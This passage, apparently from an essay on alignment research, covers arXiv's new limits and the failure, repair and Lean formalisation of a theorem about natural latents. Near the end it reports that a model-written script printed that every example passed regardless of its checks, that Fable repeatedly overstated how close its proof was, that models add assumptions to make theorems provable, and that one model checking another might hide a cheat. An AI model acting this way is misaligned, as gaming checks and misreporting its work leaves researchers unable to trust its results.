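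The limit covers all subjects together, and rejected papers count towards it, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon. Papers that a co-author submits do not count. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns to submit, which an independent researcher who writes alone cannot do. One person submitting the seven results from MIRI's December 2013 workshop to arXiv as separate papers would now need four calendar months.

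Most theorists write far fewer papers than the limit allows, so it will rarely stop them from publishing. They can also still correct their own work, because a new version of an existing paper does not count as a new submission. arXiv limits new versions to one a week, but only after the fifth. A refutation by somebody else counts if it is a separate paper, so a critic who has already submitted two papers that month must wait or post it on a forum.

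Other changes at arXiv may matter more to people outside universities. New authors often need an endorsement from an established author, and since January 2026 they can no longer use an institutional email address instead, according to the arXiv blog's *Latest news* page. The news site The Decoder reported that arXiv has also become stricter about review articles and position papers in computer science, and relies on outside peer review to screen them. A research agenda like Soares and Fallenstein's might now count as a position paper.

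These rules also affect access to the new Alignment Journal, which requires every submission to be on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers. The journal makes exceptions only for types of paper that the appropriate server does not accept, so an author whose paper arXiv rejects for another reason must post it on one of the other servers before the journal will review it. arXiv's moderators decide whether a paper is suitable to post, but they do not referee it or give authors feedback that might help them find a mistake.

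## 2015 to 2026: proof assistants and the repair of the natural latents theorem

In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar worked on the Löbian obstacle using HOL4, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a formal proof). HOL4 is subject to the obstacle too, so they assumed the existence of a very large infinite set, which let them build a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4. Their software could then take a particular statement and produce a checked proof that if the statement is provable, it is true. Assuming an endless sequence of such sets let them extend the method to cover model polymorphism, Fallenstein's technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

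HOL4 could check that these theorems followed from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions were true or that the method would help a real program. One reviewer pointed out that nobody had tried the method on a program that updates itself.

In 2026, another proof assistant settled a question in John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds looking at the same world will form roughly the same concepts. Leon Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan had already checked parts of this work by hand. Their long 2023 review restated Wentworth's main theorems more precisely and reported faults in the original proofs, but it could not have caught the mistake described below, which dates from 2025.

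### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable that helps explain what people observe, though they may not observe it directly. In the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a reader gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether somebody has goose pimples. The temperature mediates between these two observations if anyone who knows it learns nothing more about the mirror by looking at the person's skin. It is redundant across them if anyone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

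Each condition can fail slightly, and the size of the failure is a number of bits. For observations X and Y and a latent Λ:

- The mediation error is how much X still tells you about Y, on average, once you know Λ.
- One redundancy error is how much Y still tells you about Λ once you know X. The other is the same with X and Y exchanged.

These conditions define a stochastic natural latent. The mirror and the skin may give the same information about the temperature, but neither reveals it exactly. A deterministic natural latent must also be something you can nearly determine from either observation alone, such as whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror. Its redundancy errors are therefore stricter, measuring how uncertain Λ remains given X alone or Y alone.

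Wentworth and David Lorell, who had published the toy coherence theorem in 2024, asked in *Natural Latents* (2025) when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's latent is a deterministic natural latent and Bob's mediates between the observations, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations have in common, so it must contain whatever both observations reveal about Alice's.

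The theorem allows for small errors. In the paper's example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records whether most flips landed heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. Given the second batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the recorded result is 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's true bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic natural latents and claimed only that one agent's latents could be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's. They preferred deterministic natural latents, but these seemed to apply to fewer cases. In April 2025, they offered a $500 bounty for settling whether a deterministic natural latent that is nearly as good always exists when an approximate stochastic one does.

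### A factor of 9

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling a latent means drawing a new value from its distribution given Y alone. Given Y, the new latent is independent of X, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. They claimed that the other error would be at most 9 times the larger of the two original redundancy errors.

The proof had three steps:

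1. Replace the latent with one that usually shows a blank and only occasionally shows the real value. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it is enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors.
2. The errors are KL divergences, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. For tiny errors, approximate each divergence by twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance, taken between the square roots of the probabilities.
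3. Get from the old probabilities to the resampled ones in three moves, each no longer than a certain length. The whole distance is then at most three times that length, and its square is at most nine times as large.

On 22 August, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* used this result to close the bounty. The new proof started by resampling, which made one redundancy condition exact and left the other errors at no more than 9 times the original. It then considered latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. If two values of such a latent could both occur with the same observations, the proof showed that they could be merged without increasing any error. Once all such values were merged, the observations determined the latent.

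Wentworth and Lorell had spent most of four months on the problem and had expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". They now planned to largely abandon stochastic natural latents.

### How the proof failed

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty. When the proof appeared first, they decided to work through it and look for a factor smaller than 9. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it.

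A numerical counterexample with a ratio above 10 led Gillen and Harwood to the flaw. At first, one of them was convinced that it was a rounding error and spent a full day looking for the bug. They had read the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. Wentworth and Lorell had also seen similar counterexamples in their own searches and dismissed them as numerical error. Gillen and Harwood recalculated theirs with software that allows any number of digits, and the violation remained.

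The fault is in the second step. The approximation works when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. The first step makes both probabilities small but does not change their ratio. If one is 100 times the other, the true divergence is about 2.2 times the approximation, however small both become.

Gillen and Harwood wrote that a term the approximation ignores does not vanish. Wentworth and Lorell first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the term is multiplied by a probability that goes to zero. The probability does go to zero, but everything else in the formula does so at the same rate, so the ignored term never becomes negligible. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the objection after studying the counterexample.

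A simpler example than theirs shows the failure. Suppose a machine has a fault one time in a trillion. An alarm sounds whenever there is a fault, and false alarms are equally rare. X is the machine's state, Y is the alarm, and the latent is a copy of X.

| Machine | Alarm | Probability | Original latent | Resampled latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Silent | Nearly 1 | "Sound" | "Sound" |
| Sound | Rings | 1 in a trillion | "Sound" | Coin toss |
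| Faulty | Rings | 1 in a trillion | "Faulty" | Coin toss |

The original latent has only one error. Someone who hears the alarm is one bit short of knowing the latent, and the alarm rings two times in a trillion, so the error is two trillionths of a bit. According to the theorem, the new latent's error should be at most 18 trillionths of a bit, but it is about 20 trillionths. Someone who knows that the machine is sound puts the chance that the new latent is "faulty" at one in two trillion. A false alarm raises that chance to one half, a change of about 19 bits. This happens one time in a trillion, so it contributes about 19 trillionths of a bit to the error. The cases where the alarm stays silent account for the rest.

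If faults and false alarms each have a probability of one in a trillion trillion, the new error is 20 times the old one, and this ratio keeps growing as they get rarer, so no larger constant can replace the 9. The theorem required every combination to have a positive probability, and some in this example have zero probability, but replacing those zeros with small enough positive numbers would hardly change the errors.

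Wentworth and Lorell simplified Gillen and Harwood's counterexample, using probabilities as small as 10^−91, and reached the same conclusion. They were then more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory.

The example does not refute the August theorem about deterministic latents, because the original latent in the example is already deterministic and nearly perfect. But the theorem no longer had a valid proof. A notice added to the top of the post says that a step in the proof was invalid and that attempts to repair it had failed.

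The paper *Natural Latents*, dated 5 September 2025, did not need a correction, because it assumes the deterministic conditions from the start and its proofs do not use resampling. The overclaim was in the accompanying post, also called *Natural Latents*, which said that the authors could now use deterministic latents "without sacrificing generality". They withdrew this claim in an update to the post. The withdrawal did not affect the properties that had made deterministic latents attractive. For example, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had proved directly that deterministic latents are approximately unique.

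### Attempts at repair

Wentworth and Lorell posted their attempts as numbered updates under Gillen and Harwood's comment. They first considered measuring errors only by how well a latent predicts the observations. A commenter asked whether this measure would make the redundancy conditions trivial, and they agreed that it didn't work for those conditions. Swapping in a redundant latent leaves the probabilities of the observations unchanged, so the redundancy error would always be zero.

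They next conjectured that the errors from imposing two conditions in succession would add up. Lorell found a numerical counterexample to the most general version. With help from a language model, they then proved the version for the two redundancy conditions. This result didn't restore the original theorem, because it averages the error over the original probabilities instead of the resampled ones. In the alarm example, the original latent never shows "faulty" for a sound machine, so the average gives no weight to the case that causes the trouble.

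On 31 October 2025, Lorell published a proof that resampling does approximately preserve both redundancy and mediation under a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions is the mean of their KL divergences from their average. It is never more than one bit, so a one-in-a-trillion false alarm can add at most a trillionth of a bit to the error. Its square root also behaves like a distance, so Lorell could add up the errors from several steps without an approximation. If the original errors are a and b for redundancy and c for mediation, the new ones are respectively zero, at most (2√a + √b)², and at most (2√a + √c)². Each is therefore at most five times the sum of the original errors.

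This proof is correct, apart from a few slips in the notation, but it measures error differently from the rest of the theory, which uses KL divergence. Lorell was not sure whether to adopt the new measure throughout.

One reader asked a language model to search for counterexamples to Lorell's theorem and posted the result without reading the code. The first script printed at the end that all its examples verified the theorem, regardless of what its checks had found. The second raised any probability below one in ten billion to that value. A search with that minimum could not have found the alarm example, which depends on much smaller probabilities.

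Gillen and Harwood kept trying to prove the August theorem for KL divergence. Harwood pointed out that some deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information shared by X and Y. A latent that copies X has only one error, the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. If every stochastic latent had, for example, at least half the error of the best of these deterministic latents, the theorem would follow with a factor of 2.

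A commenter showed that this plan could not work in general. Let X and Y be strings of 20 random bits that agree on the first 10 and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but the constant latent, the copy of X and the copy of Y each have an error of 10 bits.

Searches over small cases were more encouraging. In the worst case Gillen and Harwood found, the deterministic error was about 1.82 times the stochastic error. They also almost had a proof for variables with two equally likely values. In January 2026, they suggested that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem "in the next year or two".

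### Lorell's proof in Lean

Seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a proof assistant, after about a month of experiments with language models. The theorem states that, for any two variables with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Lorell did not write the proof out in prose, describing it as unfit for human readers.

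Another researcher had tried to do the same thing with Anthropic's model Fable. After about two weeks, Fable claimed a similar result, and the researcher asked it to write the proof in Lean. For a week, Fable found and fixed dozens of flaws and kept reporting that it needed only a couple more sessions. The researcher gave up because they couldn't tell how much of the argument was real.

The large constant limited the theorem's usefulness. For two yes-or-no variables, the errors of the constant latent and a copy of one variable add up to at most one bit, so at least one of them has a total error of at most half a bit. With a factor of 1,771, the theorem gives a better bound only if the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.0003 bits. With a factor of 7, the error only has to be below about 0.07 bits.

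Lorell had expected to get the constant down to between 2 and 5. Readers also worked on it, mostly with language models, and posted Lean proofs with constants of 698, 517 and then 96. Alexis Olson combined Lorell's work with that of two other contributors in a single Lean proof with a constant below 7. A Lean proof for the binary case followed.

Others looked for lower bounds on the constant. Lorell had guessed from numerical tests that its true value was about 1.838, close to Gillen and Harwood's figure. Contributors then found distributions that required a constant of at least 1.937, then 1.948, then 1.96. One of them wondered whether the answer might be exactly 2, but a further example, built from 30 points on a circle, showed that the constant must be above 2. That proof used exact computer arithmetic instead of Lean. The earlier searches had concentrated on variables with two or three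 values and missed such cases.

Language models also helped to refute a proposed improvement. One contributor disliked bounding the sum of errors and wanted a deterministic latent that mediated at least as well as the stochastic one, with a bound on its redundancy error alone. A reader who said the subject was "above my head" posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent equals X in 1% of cases, chosen at random, and is otherwise blank. Its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. A constant latent mediates slightly worse, so it does not meet the mediation requirement, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, 100 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the 1% is reduced toward zero. The contributor agreed that the proposal was false and began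 looking for a weaker version.

### What Lean leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. It cannot check whether those definitions and axioms match what the author meant, so a proof with a faulty definition can still pass. Anyone relying on Lorell's proof therefore had to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it used, but could skip the thousands of lines of proof.

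One commenter could check the statement unusually well, having independently written the same conjecture in Lean, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. A short piece of code connected Lorell's proof to that version, showing that the two formulations agreed. The commenter also ran a stricter checking program designed to catch deliberate attempts to fool Lean. Another reader asked two language models to look for tricks in the proof and to compare the statement with the intended theorem. The models found no problem, but somebody replied that a model reading another model's work might adopt the same way of thinking and help hide a cheat.

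A contributor extended the theorem to any number of observations, mainly using GPT-5.6, and ran into this kind of problem. If ten small patches are taken from a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is a strong natural latent if any one patch reveals it, and a weak one if any nine together reveal it. The contributor wanted a theorem about strong latents, read the definitions, and was satisfied with them. When another reader asked how the theorem measured errors, the contributor looked again and noticed that it covered only weak latents. Lean had accepted the proof because the theorem about weak latents was true. The contributor later added proofs for strong latents and for everything in between.

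The commenter with the independent version had also seen models add assumptions to a theorem to make it easier to prove. Checking the proof alone will not reveal this, because the proof can be valid with the extra assumptions. A reader has to compare the theorem's assumptions with the ones the author intended.

Even the announced constant can differ from the one in the main theorem. When the constant fell to 698, Claude Opus 5 rebuilt the project and confirmed that the proof had no placeholders for missing steps and used only Lean's three standard axioms. But it found the new constant only in an intermediate result, while the main theorems still had 1,771. Citing those theorems for 698 would have been an overclaim, although carrying the new constant through to them was probably routine.

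Lean also can't settle whether KL divergence is the right measure of error, which Lorell had questioned in October 2025. A proof can also pass Lean's check without explaining anything. When a reader asked why such a simple statement was so hard to prove, Lorell had no idea and had not studied the proof's internals carefully, which Lorell called "both a cost and selling point" of using Lean. Lorell hoped that a proof with a nearly optimal constant would be more informative, since a proof that gives a constant of 500 when the true value is around 2 probably relies on steps that have little to do with the problem. One contributor, who had used a great many tokens on lowering the constant, doubted that the theorem was especially important to natural abstractions research.
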